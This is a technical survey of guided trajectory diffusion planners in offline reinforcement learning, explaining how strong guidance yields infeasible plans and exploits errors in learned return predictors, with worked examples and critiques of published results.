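# Infeasible plans and value-function exploitation in strongly guided trajectory diffusion

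## How a diffusion model of trajectories plans by guided sampling

A trajectory diffusion model is a neural network that generates plans, which are sequences of states (often with the actions in between) for a robot or other agent to follow. Like many image generators, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps. On its own, the model produces plans that resemble its training data. To get plans that are better than the typical recorded one, researchers add guidance, a term that pushes each denoising step toward plans for which a second network predicts a high reward. A number called the guidance scale sets the strength of the push. When the push is strong, the model can produce plans that pass through walls, plans unlike anything in the data, and plans that look good only because the second network overestimates their reward.

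### Learning from recordings

These planners come from offline reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior. Offline, the agent has only a fixed set of trajectories that some other controller or a person recorded, and it cannot experiment further. Each recorded step holds a state s_t (for a walking robot, roughly its joint angles and velocities), an action a_t and a reward r. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

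J(τ) = Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)

The aim is behavior with a higher return than the recordings typically show. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the key challenge is distributional shift. A learned policy acts differently from whoever made the recordings, so it reaches situations that the recordings do not cover, where no data supports its estimates.

### One planning cycle of Diffuser

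Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, brought diffusion models to this problem with a planner called Diffuser. It represents a plan as an array with one column per time step:

```
τ = [ s_0  s_1  ...  s_T ]
    [ a_0  a_1  ...  a_T ]
```

Diffuser fills in all the columns at once, whereas older planners predict one state after another, and it treats actions as extra rows. During training, the diffusion network receives a recorded stretch of behavior with Gaussian noise added at a random level i, and learns to predict that noise. A standard formula then converts the prediction into μ, the mean of a slightly cleaner plan. Within one denoising step, each column depends only on its neighbors in time, so a single step can enforce only local consistency. Many steps spread that consistency over the whole plan.

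A separate network, the return predictor Ĵ, learns from the same trajectories to output the total discounted reward of a plan, including plans that still contain noise. With both networks trained, planning runs as follows:

1. The agent observes its current state s, and the sampler fills the array with pure Gaussian noise, τ^N.
2. At noise level i, the diffusion network computes the mean μ for the next, cleaner version of the plan.
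3. The return predictor supplies the gradient ∇Ĵ(μ), the direction in which a small change to the array raises the predicted return fastest.
4. The sampler draws the next version from a Gaussian with a shifted mean, τ^(i−1) ~ N(μ + αΣ^i∇Ĵ(μ), Σ^i). Here Σ^i is the covariance of the noise that belongs to this step anyway, and α is the guidance scale.
5. The sampler overwrites the first state of the plan with s, so that the plan begins where the agent actually is.
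6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until no noise remains. The agent executes the first action, observes the new state, and plans again from the beginning.

In the locomotion experiments, a plan covered 32 time steps and took 20 denoising steps, with α set to 0.1 for nearly every task. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) still uses the fixed first state and the shifted mean, and adds a second gradient from a learned transition model.

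Step 3 shows why that second gradient is needed. The gradient in that step covers the whole array, including future states. An agent can choose its actions, but the physics of the system determines which states follow, and the guidance term changes both as if they could be chosen freely. The next denoising step has to make the states and actions consistent again.

Some tasks, such as reaching a given place, need no return predictor. The sampler can fix the last state as well as the first and let the diffusion network fill in the states between them, much as an image model fills in a missing patch. Janner and colleagues called this inpainting and used it for their maze experiments.

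### The distribution that guidance aims at

Behind the procedure stands a target distribution over plans:

p̃(τ) ∝ p_θ(τ) · exp(αJ(τ))

The first factor is the density that the diffusion model has learned from the recordings. The second comes from control as inference, which assigns each time step a probability of being "optimal" proportional to exp(r). The product of these probabilities over the time steps is proportional to the exponential of the return, which α sharpens or flattens. The gradient of this factor's logarithm is α∇J, which gives the shift in step 4. The same reward-weighted form appears in *Optimization and Generation in Aerodynamics Inverse Design* (2026), whose reinforcement-learning tests follow the Diffuser pipeline.

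The density factor is meant to keep plans feasible, because recorded trajectories obey the laws of motion and a plan with high density under p_θ should too. The exponential factor favors plans that achieve the goal. Because the two factors are multiplied, a high enough return can outweigh a low density. If two plans' returns differ by 10, the exponential factor favors the better one by about 2.7 to 1 at α = 0.1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at α = 1. At α = 1, the higher-return plan therefore has the higher combined score even if the diffusion model rates it 20,000 times less likely. A large α can thus favor high-return but implausible plans even when every network is perfect.

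In practice, the networks are imperfect and the sampler only approximates its target. It uses Ĵ in place of J, and because exact sampling from p̃ is intractable, Janner and colleagues rely on an approximation that holds when the optimality probability varies smoothly with the plan.

Diffuser's method is called classifier guidance because, in image generation, the second network was an image classifier. Classifier-free guidance does without the second network. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) used it in a planner called Decision Diffuser, which generates only states and leaves the actions to an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action connecting one state to the next. The diffusion network learns to predict the noise ε both with and without a label y, such as the return scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At planning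 time the sampler sets y = 1 and combines the two predictions as ε(τ^i) + α[ε(τ^i, y) − ε(τ^i)]. With α = 1 this is the labeled prediction, and a larger α extrapolates past it, so the guidance scales of the two methods are not comparable. Ajay and colleagues write that their planner does not face the risk of distributional shift because it learns by maximum likelihood. That argument applies to training, but not obviously to sampling with α above 1, where the combined prediction is one the network never learned to make.

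A planner can also sample several plans without guidance and execute the one with the highest predicted return. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with both forms of guidance.

### Infeasible, out-of-distribution and low-return plans

It is easy to treat "bad plan" as a single category, and much of the confusion about guidance starts there.

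An infeasible plan contains a transition that the real system cannot make. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis by Automatic Detection of Infeasible Plans*, show Diffuser plans for a large maze that run straight through walls. Such a plan starts in the right place and ends at the goal, so its return would be high if it could be executed, perhaps higher than that of any feasible route. Diffuser's published maze method uses inpainting without a return gradient, which suggests that strong guidance is not the only source of infeasible plans.

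An out-of-distribution plan is unlike the training data, but there may be nothing wrong with it. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight trajectories, and it produced V-shaped plans by joining two lines where they cross. An agent can follow such a plan, and it earns the full reward if the plan ends at the goal. This kind of stitching is one of the method's main attractions, and a filter that rejected every unfamiliar plan would prevent it.

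A plan can be feasible and similar to the training data but still have a low return. In the maze data, the recorded controller travels between random locations, so a plan that copies one of its trips usually ends away from the goal and earns little or no reward.

An infeasible plan can also consist entirely of states and actions found in the data. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) constructs such an example by shuffling the actions within a short window of a recorded trajectory, so that the actions no longer produce the states. The shuffled sequence as a whole is out of distribution, because the real system could never have generated it, but a test that examined states and actions separately would miss this. The paper concludes that feasibility should be a signal distinct from value, rather than something a single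 return predictor must also judge.

An infeasible plan has no true return of its own, because the system departs from the plan as soon as the agent tries to execute it. Here J means the total reward the agent receives after taking the planned actions, which can differ greatly from the sum of rewards along the planned states. Value exploitation means raising the predicted return Ĵ by moving to plans where the prediction is too high, and it can happen with feasible plans too.

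### The benchmarks

Most of the experiments use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulators for offline reinforcement learning. Block stacking comes from the Diffuser paper.

| Benchmark | Task | Recorded data | Meaning of a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Move a ball through a flat maze to a fixed goal | A scripted controller traveling between random places | The return of that controller |
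| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze, with reward only at the goal | A trained walking policy following waypoints | The estimated maximum |
| MuJoCo locomotion | Make a simulated hopper, cheetah or walker run forward | Partly trained agents, expert agents, or mixtures | The return of a trained expert agent |
| Kitchen | Use a robot arm to open a microwave, move a kettle, switch on a light and slide open a cabinet | Human demonstrations | The estimated maximum |
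| Block stacking | Stack blocks with a robot arm, sometimes in a set order | 10,000 demonstrations from a scripted planner | A perfectly executed stack |

The D4RL scores are normalized:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 is the level of an agent that acts at random, and the last column of the table gives what 100 represents. Diffuser scored between 113.9 and 123.0 on the three mazes, where 100 is the score of the controller that collected the data, not the maximum possible. On locomotion it averaged 77.5, close to the best earlier methods. Of the 2022 results, only the locomotion scores test guidance by a return predictor. The block-stacking runs used either no guidance or functions that specify a final arrangement and a contact with the block.

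Comparing scores across years needs some care. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that D4RL is still the default benchmark in its field but depends on unmaintained simulator software. Minari's replacement datasets use different reference returns in places. The cheetah expert in its locomotion collection, for instance, earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's, so a score of 100 there requires a higher return. A more basic limitation is that a normalized score is an average of returns, so it drops both when plans are infeasible and when the return predictor is wrong, and it does not show which happened.

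### Why planning by sampling looked safer

Planning with a learned model had usually meant training a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then using an optimizer to search this dynamics model for the action sequence with the highest predicted return. The search finds good plans, but it also exploits the model's errors. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) described planning as an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model, by analogy with images altered until a classifier confidently mislabels them. In one test, on a simulated chemical reactor, the optimizer had to raise the production rate from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The real process diverged from the model's predictions and exceeded its pressure limit of 300 kPa. On the cheetah task, the more efficient gradient-based optimizer failed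 completely, while the cross-entropy method, a cruder search that repeatedly samples action sequences and keeps the best, still reached a return of about 11,000.

Boney and colleagues maximized the predicted return plus a multiple of log p(τ), where p is the density of past trajectories, to penalize unfamiliar plans. With this penalty, the gradient-based optimizer reached about 12,800 on the same task. The logarithm of Diffuser's target, log p_θ(τ) + αJ(τ), has the same two terms, but the weight is on the return instead of the log density. In this sense, Diffuser is a later version of the penalty method, except that it samples from the combined distribution rather than searching for its peak, and has no separate dynamics model.

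The older problem still occurs in DINO-WM, a recent model that predicts the future in the feature space of an image encoder. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the cross-entropy method on DINO-WM for a task that requires passing through a door in a wall. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the model's predicted cost kept falling.

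Janner and colleagues started from the same observation, that optimized plans often look "more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". They therefore made planning nearly identical to sampling, so that plans come from a model of real trajectories and no separate optimizer can exploit the model's errors. They also tested Diffuser with a separate optimizer, using it as the dynamics model inside MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which simulates many random action sequences and averages them, giving more weight to the successful ones. This performed no better than random. They took this as a sign that Diffuser's strength comes from coupling the model with the planner rather than from more accurate prediction.

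That reading is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the paper reports the result in a single sentence, without scores. MPPI also did poorly in the maze experiments, where it had the true dynamics and no model errors to exploit, so it can fail without exploiting model errors.

Guided sampling still involves optimization, because each plan passes through a series of gradient steps that raise the output of a learned network. That network is now the return predictor instead of a dynamics model, but it too was trained only on the recorded data. When α is zero, the predictor has no influence. As α grows, the sampler behaves more like an optimizer of Ĵ, restrained only by the learned density. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in planning under safety limits and attributes it to the reward gradient, which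 perturbs sampling even though the model can represent safe trajectories well enough. In strongly guided planners, the return predictor may bring back the exploitation that Diffuser's designers set out to avoid.

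## How guidance pushes plans away from the training data

Even without a return gradient, as in Diffuser's maze plans, several things can make a plan infeasible.

### Infeasible plans without reward guidance

A noisy plan τ^i mixes a clean plan τ^0 with Gaussian noise ε:

τ^i = √c_i · τ^0 + √(1 − c_i) · ε

Here c_i falls from 1 for a clean plan to nearly 0 for pure noise. Many clean plans could lie behind the same noisy one. A network that predicts the noise also gives an estimate of their average, through an identity known as Tweedie's formula:

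E[τ^0 | τ^i] ≈ (τ^i − √(1 − c_i) · ε_θ(τ^i)) / √c_i

The average of feasible plans can be infeasible. Suppose half of the recorded trajectories pass an obstacle on the left, at x = −1, and half on the right, at x = +1. After adding noise with standard deviation σ, the average clean value given a noisy value x is tanh(x/σ²). At σ = 1, a noisy value of 0.2 gives an average of about 0.2, which lies inside the obstacle. An infeasible average does no harm early in sampling, because many denoising steps follow. At σ = 0.2, the same noisy value gives 0.9999, which is almost exactly the right-hand route.

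The correct average therefore switches between the routes over a narrower range as the noise falls. Its slope at the center is 25 at σ = 0.2 and 100 at σ = 0.1. Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions, and a network that underestimates the slope leaves some plans between the two routes, inside the obstacle. Using too few denoising steps can also leave plans there if the last average still covers very different plans.

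Fixing the start and goal states can also make a plan infeasible, because the plan's length is fixed too. A plan of 32 states between points 5 units apart must contain a step of at least 0.16 units. If the agent can move at most 0.1 units per time step, no diffusion model could make that plan feasible.

The model may not find a feasible route even when one exists. *Cold Diffusion on the Replay Buffer* (Wang, Oba and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes to the start or goal often led Diffuser to plan through obstacles, especially when the training data did not contain those states. In the paper's simulations, Diffuser picked up and placed a block in 92% of trials without a wall and 47% with one. Adding a wall reduced success less when the arm had to push a block (from 71% to 59%) or reach a point (from 100% to 98%). Some failures were unrelated to walls, so these rates only roughly indicate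 how often the plans were infeasible.

Wang and colleagues attribute infeasible plans to the Gaussian starting noise, which scatters intermediate states inside walls. That can be only part of the explanation, because an exact denoiser would start from the same noise and still end at feasible plans. Wang and colleagues also point out that moving each state of a finished plan to the nearest recorded state would not help. The states would gather on both sides of the wall, and the agent would get stuck on one side.

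Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, checked Maze2D plans for wall crossings, again giving the planner only a start and a goal. They counted a start-goal pair as a failure if any of its sampled plans crossed a wall. Diffuser failed on some pairs, particularly in the large maze. Sampling more plans per pair can raise this count but not lower it, so it does not show what fraction of the plans were infeasible.

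### The gradient that exact guidance needs

Now suppose the planner wants high returns and knows the return J of every clean plan perfectly. Its target is the reward-weighted distribution p̃(τ^0) ∝ p(τ^0) · exp(αJ(τ^0)). The sampler works on noisy plans, so it needs the corresponding distribution at each noise level. Adding noise to plans from the target gives

p̃_i(τ^i) ∝ ∫ q(τ^i | τ^0) · p(τ^0) · exp(αJ(τ^0)) dτ^0

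where q(τ^i | τ^0) is the probability density of the noisy plan given the clean one. By Bayes' rule, q(τ^i | τ^0) · p(τ^0) equals p_i(τ^i) · q(τ^0 | τ^i). The factor p_i(τ^i) does not depend on τ^0, so it comes out of the integral:

p̃_i(τ^i) ∝ p_i(τ^i) · E[exp(αJ(τ^0)) | τ^i]

Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to τ^i gives

∇ log p̃_i(τ^i) = ∇ log p_i(τ^i) + ∇ log E[exp(αJ(τ^0)) | τ^i]

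The diffusion network already supplies the first term. The second term is exact guidance. The sampled plans would follow the target distribution if this guidance were used with small enough steps. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) derived this result in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and showed that Diffuser and other earlier methods use a different gradient.

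### What a mean-squared-error predictor learns instead

Diffuser trains its return predictor on noisy plans, minimizing the squared difference between the output and the return of the clean plan. The output with the smallest average squared error is the mean return, E[J(τ^0) | τ^i], so an ideal predictor of this kind supplies the guidance α∇E[J(τ^0) | τ^i]. The exponential function is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

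αE[J(τ^0) | τ^i] ≤ log E[exp(αJ(τ^0)) | τ^i]

For α > 0, the two sides are equal only if all the clean plans that could lie behind τ^i have the same return. Otherwise the left side is too low. But guidance uses slopes, not heights, and one function can lie below another and still have the same slope. A series expansion shows when the slopes differ:

log E[exp(αJ)] = αE[J] + (α²/2)Var[J] + higher-order terms

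To leading order, the guidance that Diffuser omits is α²/2 times the gradient of the variance of the return. This term grows with the square of α, while the guidance that Diffuser applies grows only in proportion to α. Diffuser omits nothing if the variance and the higher-order terms are the same for every noisy plan.

An example with two routes shows how large the error can be. Suppose a noisy plan could have come from a route with return 0 or a route with return 10, and let p be the probability that it came from the better one. With α = 1, the ideal mean-squared-error predictor outputs 10p, while the exact expression is log(1 − p + p·exp(10)). Moving the plan toward the better route raises the log-odds of p at a constant rate, and the table gives the strength of the push from each expression in units of that rate.

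| Probability p of the better route | Push from the mean-squared-error predictor | Exact push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The predictor's push is ten times too weak when the better route is still unlikely, five times too strong halfway between the routes, and ten times too strong once the better route is nearly certain. Diffuser's guidance is therefore not simply too weak. Raising α tenfold to correct the first row would produce a push of 25 in the second, where 0.5 would be right.

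Some methods skip the noise-trained predictor and compute J(E[τ^0 | τ^i]), the return of the average clean plan. This approach is called diffusion posterior sampling. If the average plan runs through an obstacle, these methods compute the return of a plan that no agent could carry out. Lu and colleagues found this approach clearly worse than the mean-squared-error predictor.

Contrastive energy prediction aims to learn the exact gradient, where "energy" means the negative of the return. Training adds noise to K clean samples, and a network f assigns a score to each noisy sample. Training then adjusts f until each sample's share of the total, exp(f_k)/Σ_j exp(f_j), matches its share of the exponentiated returns, exp(αJ_k)/Σ_j exp(αJ_j). Because f receives only the noisy samples, its output approaches log E[exp(αJ) | τ^i] plus a constant, where the expectation averages over the clean samples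 that could have produced τ^i. The constant disappears from the gradient. This result holds in the limit of unlimited data and network capacity, and the normalized shares also introduce a bias that vanishes only as K grows.

In two-dimensional tests, the method reproduced the target distribution better than the alternatives did, especially at large α. For reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues applied it to single actions rather than whole plans. Their system averaged 86.6 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, against 75.3 for Diffuser in the same comparison, but the two systems differ in much more than their guidance. The contrastive method also did better than the mean-squared-error predictor when Lu and colleagues compared guidance methods within their own system, which is a more informative test.

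Regressing on the exponentiated return itself also leads to exact guidance in theory, but in the reinforcement-learning tests it generally did worse than the ordinary mean-squared-error predictor. Lu and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability, because the exponential magnifies errors in a learned value.

Lu and colleagues' method also has two separate strength settings, the α inside the exponential and a number s that multiplies the finished gradient. These would be equivalent for a mean-squared-error predictor, but not for exact guidance. They found that raising α alone was not enough on complex tasks and that they also needed a larger s, perhaps because the networks were too small. With s above 1, however, the sampler in general no longer follows the target distribution, so even this method loses its guarantee when the guidance is strong.

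### The guidance-gap proposition

Lee and Choi argue that inexact guidance is the main cause of infeasible plans, and that the problem gets worse with longer plans and larger state spaces. Their guidance gap is the length of the difference between the exact gradient and the mean-squared-error gradient, with α = 1. Their proposition concerns plans with d entries in total. It states that if J is not constant, there is a noisy plan τ^i for which

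‖∇ log E[exp(J) | τ^i] − ∇E[J | τ^i]‖ ≥ C√d / √(1 − c_i)

where C is positive and does not depend on d.

This does not hold when the recorded plans follow a Gaussian distribution and the return is linear, J(τ) = w·τ. The clean plans that could have produced a noisy plan τ^i then also follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every τ^i. For a Gaussian, the series expansion above ends after the variance term, so log E[exp(J)] = E[J] + Var[J]/2. The variance does not depend on τ^i, so its gradient is zero. The two kinds of guidance are therefore the same for every noisy plan and every d, even though J is not constant.

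No assumption in the proof's appendix rules this case out. The proof requires only that J is not constant, and it treats the clean plans behind τ^i as a Gaussian centered on τ^i/√c_i, with no influence from the training data. A linear return gives a zero gap under this Gaussian assumption too. In the proof, the gap equals ‖E[δε]‖ / √(1 − c_i), with δ = exp(J)/E[exp(J)] − J. The proof then uses the fact that ε has a length of about √d in high dimensions, and claims that τ^i can be chosen so that δ stays well aligned with ε. This claim assumes what the proof needs to establish. With a linear return, the two parts of δ contribute equal and opposite amounts to E[δε] for every τ^i.

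The factor √d is also a problem because the gap depends on the length of the average E[δε], and averaging cancels most of ε, whose typical length is about √d. The proof assumes that the entries of ε are independent with variance 1, so Bessel's inequality gives ‖E[δε]‖ ≤ the standard deviation of δ. The gap can therefore grow like √d only if that standard deviation grows at least as fast. Returns may well vary more when a plan covers more time steps, but that would depend on the task and wouldn't follow from higher dimension alone.

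A plan can stay on the data manifold even when there is a gap between the gradients. In the two-route case, the gradients differ by large factors. But as the noise falls, their pushes both fade near either route, and an exact denoiser pulls the plan onto one of them. The gap changes how often the sampler ends on each route. In the Gaussian case the gap is zero, but a large α still moves plans far beyond the recorded ones.

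Lee and Choi also assume that clean plans lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which weakens their explanation. Noise perpendicular to the subspace carries no information about the clean plan, so both E[J | τ^i] and log E[exp(J) | τ^i] depend only on the part of τ^i inside the subspace, and their gradients point along it. An ideal mean-squared-error predictor could push a plan along the subspace to a place without data, perhaps through a wall, but not off the subspace. Leaving the manifold requires something else, such as a curved manifold, large steps or errors in the trained networks. The wall crossings that Lee and Choi counted in Maze2D are not evidence for the gap either, because that planner received only a start and a goal. Their projection method may still help, because it moves plans back toward the data regardless of why they left it.

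### An example with one action and one next state

A one-step example shows how guidance can make a plan violate the dynamics even where the gap is zero. The agent starts at 0. Recorded actions a are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The next state is s′ = a + e, where e is a random error with standard deviation 0.1. The reward is s′, and α = 5.

The target distribution multiplies the recorded density by exp(5s′), which equals exp(5a)·exp(5e), where e = s′ − a is the random error. Multiplying a Gaussian density of variance v by exp(5x) moves its mean by 5v, so the mean action moves by 5, or five standard deviations, while the mean mismatch s′ − a moves by only 0.05. Plans from the target are nearly consistent with the laws of motion but far outside the data, where only about one action in 3.5 million exceeds 5. The small mismatch is a form of optimism, because the weighting favors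 high values of the random error, as if the agent could choose them.

By contrast, a single guidance step can shift s′ without changing the action. The gradient of the reward with respect to (a, s′) is (0, 1). If the noise in this denoising step is independent for a and s′, with standard deviation 0.5 for each, the shift αΣ∇J is 5 × 0.25 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.25). The mismatch therefore grows by 1.25, more than 12 times its standard deviation in the data.

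Exact weighting and the guidance step start from the same gradient but multiply it by different covariances. Exact weighting uses the covariance of the data, in which actions and next states are positively correlated, while the guidance step uses the covariance of the sampling noise, in which they are uncorrelated.

Denoising has to restore the connection between the action and the next state. Given the shifted plan (0, 1.25) and a noise level of 0.5, a perfect denoiser estimates a clean plan with a = 0.54 and s′ = 0.57. It transfers part of the shift in the next state to the action, which reduces the mismatch to 0.03. Over many steps, guidance on states changes the actions in this way.

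The repair weakens as the noise falls. Once the noise is smaller than the physical error of 0.1, the denoiser leaves most of a mismatch in place, because the mismatch could easily be part of a genuine recording. The table shows this for the same example, ignoring the rescaling by √c_i. It also lists the gradient from an ideal predictor trained on noisy plans, which in this Gaussian case is the exact guidance divided by α.

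| Standard deviation of the noise | Ideal gradient for the action | Ideal gradient for the next state | Share of a mismatch left after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 98% |

At high noise, the gradient of an ideal predictor pushes the action and the next state almost equally, so it causes far less mismatch between them than the raw reward gradient does. This advantage disappears near the end of sampling, because even the ideal gradient then acts almost entirely on the next state, and the denoiser no longer adjusts the action to match.

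### Guidance in the last denoising steps

The factor Σ^i limits the damage because it shrinks with the noise. At a noise level of 0.05, the raw reward gradient shifts the next state by only 5 × 0.0025 = 0.0125. Late guidance becomes dangerous when α is very large, when the sampler applies guidance several times at one noise level, or when the predictor's gradient is steep for nearly clean plans.

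A predictor can have a steep gradient even if it is perfectly accurate on clean plans. Suppose the example has no random error, so that s′ = a in every recording. The formulas s′, a and s′ + 100(s′ − a) all give the correct return for every recorded plan, but their gradients with respect to (a, s′) are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−100, 101). The third formula predicts a much higher return when s′ exceeds a, and clean recordings can't rule it out because they contain no such mismatch. Training on very noisy plans can, because they pair mismatched actions and states with the returns of the original clean plans. As the noise approaches zero, these examples disappear, and the training data no longer determine the gradient in directions that leave the data manifold.

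The strength of guidance at each noise level also matters when developers use rewards to fine-tune a diffusion model instead of steering its samples. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) show that many such fine-tuning methods fit one framework and differ mainly in how they estimate the guidance and how strongly they apply it at each noise level.

In the algorithm that Janner and colleagues published, no denoising follows the last guidance shift. But DI-engine's *Source code for ding.model.template.diffusion*, an open-source implementation of Diffuser's sampler, computes the gradient at the current noisy plan and applies the shift before running the diffusion network. Every shift, including the last, therefore passes through the denoiser at least once. The code also multiplies the gradient by the step's variance. In the final step that variance is zero, which the code replaces with 10⁻²⁰ to avoid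 taking the logarithm of zero, so the final shift is negligible.

That leaves the few steps just before the end, where the variance is small but not zero. DI-engine can switch guidance off below a chosen noise level, but the default of 0 leaves it on throughout. Another option, off by default, limits every entry of the estimated clean plan to between −1 and 1. This can stop a single action or state from running far outside a normalized range, but it does not check whether an action would lead to the next state in the plan.

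How strongly a planner is guided depends on the number of pushes per noise level as well as the guidance scale α. DI-engine applies one push by default, while Hugging Face's version of Diffuser applies two, which matches the original implementation according to its documentation. If the gradient changes little between pushes, two at α = 0.1 have about the same effect as one at α = 0.2.

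## How guidance exploits errors in the predicted return

Ideally, a planner would sample from p(τ) · exp(αJ(τ)), where J is the true return. The true return of a new plan is unknown, so the planner uses a predicted return Ĵ and samples from p(τ) · exp(αĴ(τ)) instead. If Ĵ overestimates the return of some plans, the planner samples them too often, even with exact guidance, a perfect denoiser and arbitrarily small steps.

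### What a good fit leaves open

Diffuser's return predictor, which has the same structure as the first half of the diffusion network, learns to predict the observed returns of recorded plans from noisy versions of them. Janner and colleagues trained both networks on the same trajectories, so both lack data in the same regions. When guidance moves a plan away from the recorded ones, the predicted return becomes unreliable, and so does the learned density that should keep the plan close to them.

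A small error on held-out recordings is no evidence that the predicted return is accurate for plans far from the data. Even close to the data, it is only weak evidence that the gradient is accurate. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a prediction changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10, and guidance uses only the slope. Trained networks seldom contain such regular ripples, and the noise added in training favors smoother functions, but squared-error training constrains the slope only indirectly.

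Let e(τ) = Ĵ(τ) − J(τ) be the predictor's error. Since ∇Ĵ = ∇J + ∇e, guidance moves plans toward higher error as readily as toward higher return. For an exact sampler, the average error changes with the guidance scale as follows:

d/dα E_α[e] = Cov_α(e, Ĵ) = Var_α(e) + Cov_α(e, J)

The subscript marks an average over plans sampled at scale α. If the error is unrelated to the true return, the last term is zero, and the average overestimate grows at a rate equal to the variance of the error.

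A well-fitted predictor delays this growth. If its high predictions were too high on average, shrinking all predictions toward their mean would reduce the squared error, so a good fit leaves no covariance between e and Ĵ on plans like the recorded ones. The overestimate therefore starts to grow only once guidance has changed which plans the sampler draws. With an overfitted predictor, even very weak guidance favors overestimated plans, because the highest predictions partly reflect recorded returns that were high by chance.

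### An example with an unbiased predictor

Suppose a single number x summarizes each plan, such as how fast a robot runs compared with the recorded average. For unguided plans, x follows N(0, 1), and the true return is J = x − x²/4. Running faster raises the return up to x = 2, but beyond that the robot falls too often. The straight line that best fits J on these plans is Ĵ = x − 1/4. It is correct on average and accounts for 89% of the variance in the return.

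Weighting N(0, 1) by exp(αx) moves its mean to α, so exact guidance with Ĵ samples from N(α, 1). The last column of the table shows the result of exact guidance with the true return J instead of Ĵ.

| Guidance scale α | Average predicted return | Average true return | Average true return if J guides the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.81 |
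| 6 | 5.75 | −3.25 | 0.88 |

At α = 4, the guided plans are no better than the unguided ones, although the predicted return has risen by 4. At α = 6, they are much worse. The predictor was unbiased on the data, and sampling was exact. Even Diffuser's form of guidance would be exact here, because the predictor and the distribution are simple. The overestimate is α²/4, so it starts small and then grows quickly. At α = 4, half of the guided plans have x above 4, compared with about 3 in 100,000 unguided plans.

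Strong guidance is harmless in the last column because the true return stops rising at x = 2. At α = 2, guiding with the wrong predictor gives a slightly better result than guiding with the true return, because the predictor's straight line pushes plans further. An error in Ĵ does harm only when guidance moves plans to where the error is large.

More recordings would not have helped, because the best straight line is the same with unlimited data. A predictor with an x² term would have fitted J perfectly. In practice, nobody knows the right form in advance, and a flexible network can fit the recordings equally well while predicting many different values at x = 6.

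### How far the comparison with adversarial examples goes

Guidance changes a plan along the gradient of Ĵ, much as an attacker changes an image to fool a classifier, so it can exploit the same kind of error. An attacker usually keeps the changed image close to the original, whereas a guided plan can move as far as α and the learned density allow. The denoiser removes some changes that do not resemble the data. But the predictor in the example had only one input and no ripples, and its error came from ordinary extrapolation, which a smoother network would not fix.

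The gradient of a learned critic can also improve performance. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) steers a frozen vision-language-action policy, a model that converts camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of robot actions. Across three tasks, with 40 episodes per method on each task, following the critic's gradient raised the success rate by 25.0 percentage points, while guidance in random directions lowered it by 13.3 points. The critic's gradient was therefore informative, and the harm from random guidance was not caused by overestimated values.

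That critic scores an estimate of the finished actions, not the noisy ones. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same with its QGF method, which makes the estimate in a single large step, according to *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026). Scoring the estimate removes the need to train a critic that is accurate at every noise level, which *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) also aims to avoid. But as with diffusion posterior sampling, the estimate may be an average that resembles no recorded action.

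### Overestimated values of unseen actions

Offline reinforcement learning had this problem before diffusion planners existed. Many of its methods learn a function Q(s, a) that predicts the return after taking action a in state s. Q-learning fits this function to the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions in the next state, including ones never recorded there. Taking a maximum favors overestimates. If ten actions all have a true value of 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5.

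Bootstrapping, which uses one estimate as the training target for another, spreads the error. The inflated value of the next state enters the target for the current state, then the target for the state before that. If each step adds an overestimate of 1 and γ is 0.99, the accumulated error approaches 99. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes a further feedback loop. Because neural networks are smooth, raising the value of a recorded action also raises the values of unseen actions near it, which can raise the next round of targets until training diverges. An offline agent cannot correct its estimate by trying the overrated action, as an agent that can experiment would.

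Gulcehre and colleagues replaced the maximum in the target with the value of the action that the recorded agent took next. The estimates then describe the recorded behavior, and no unseen action enters a target. The agent takes a maximum only once, when it chooses an action, but this step still requires extrapolation. Combined with a penalty on unseen actions, the change reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude.

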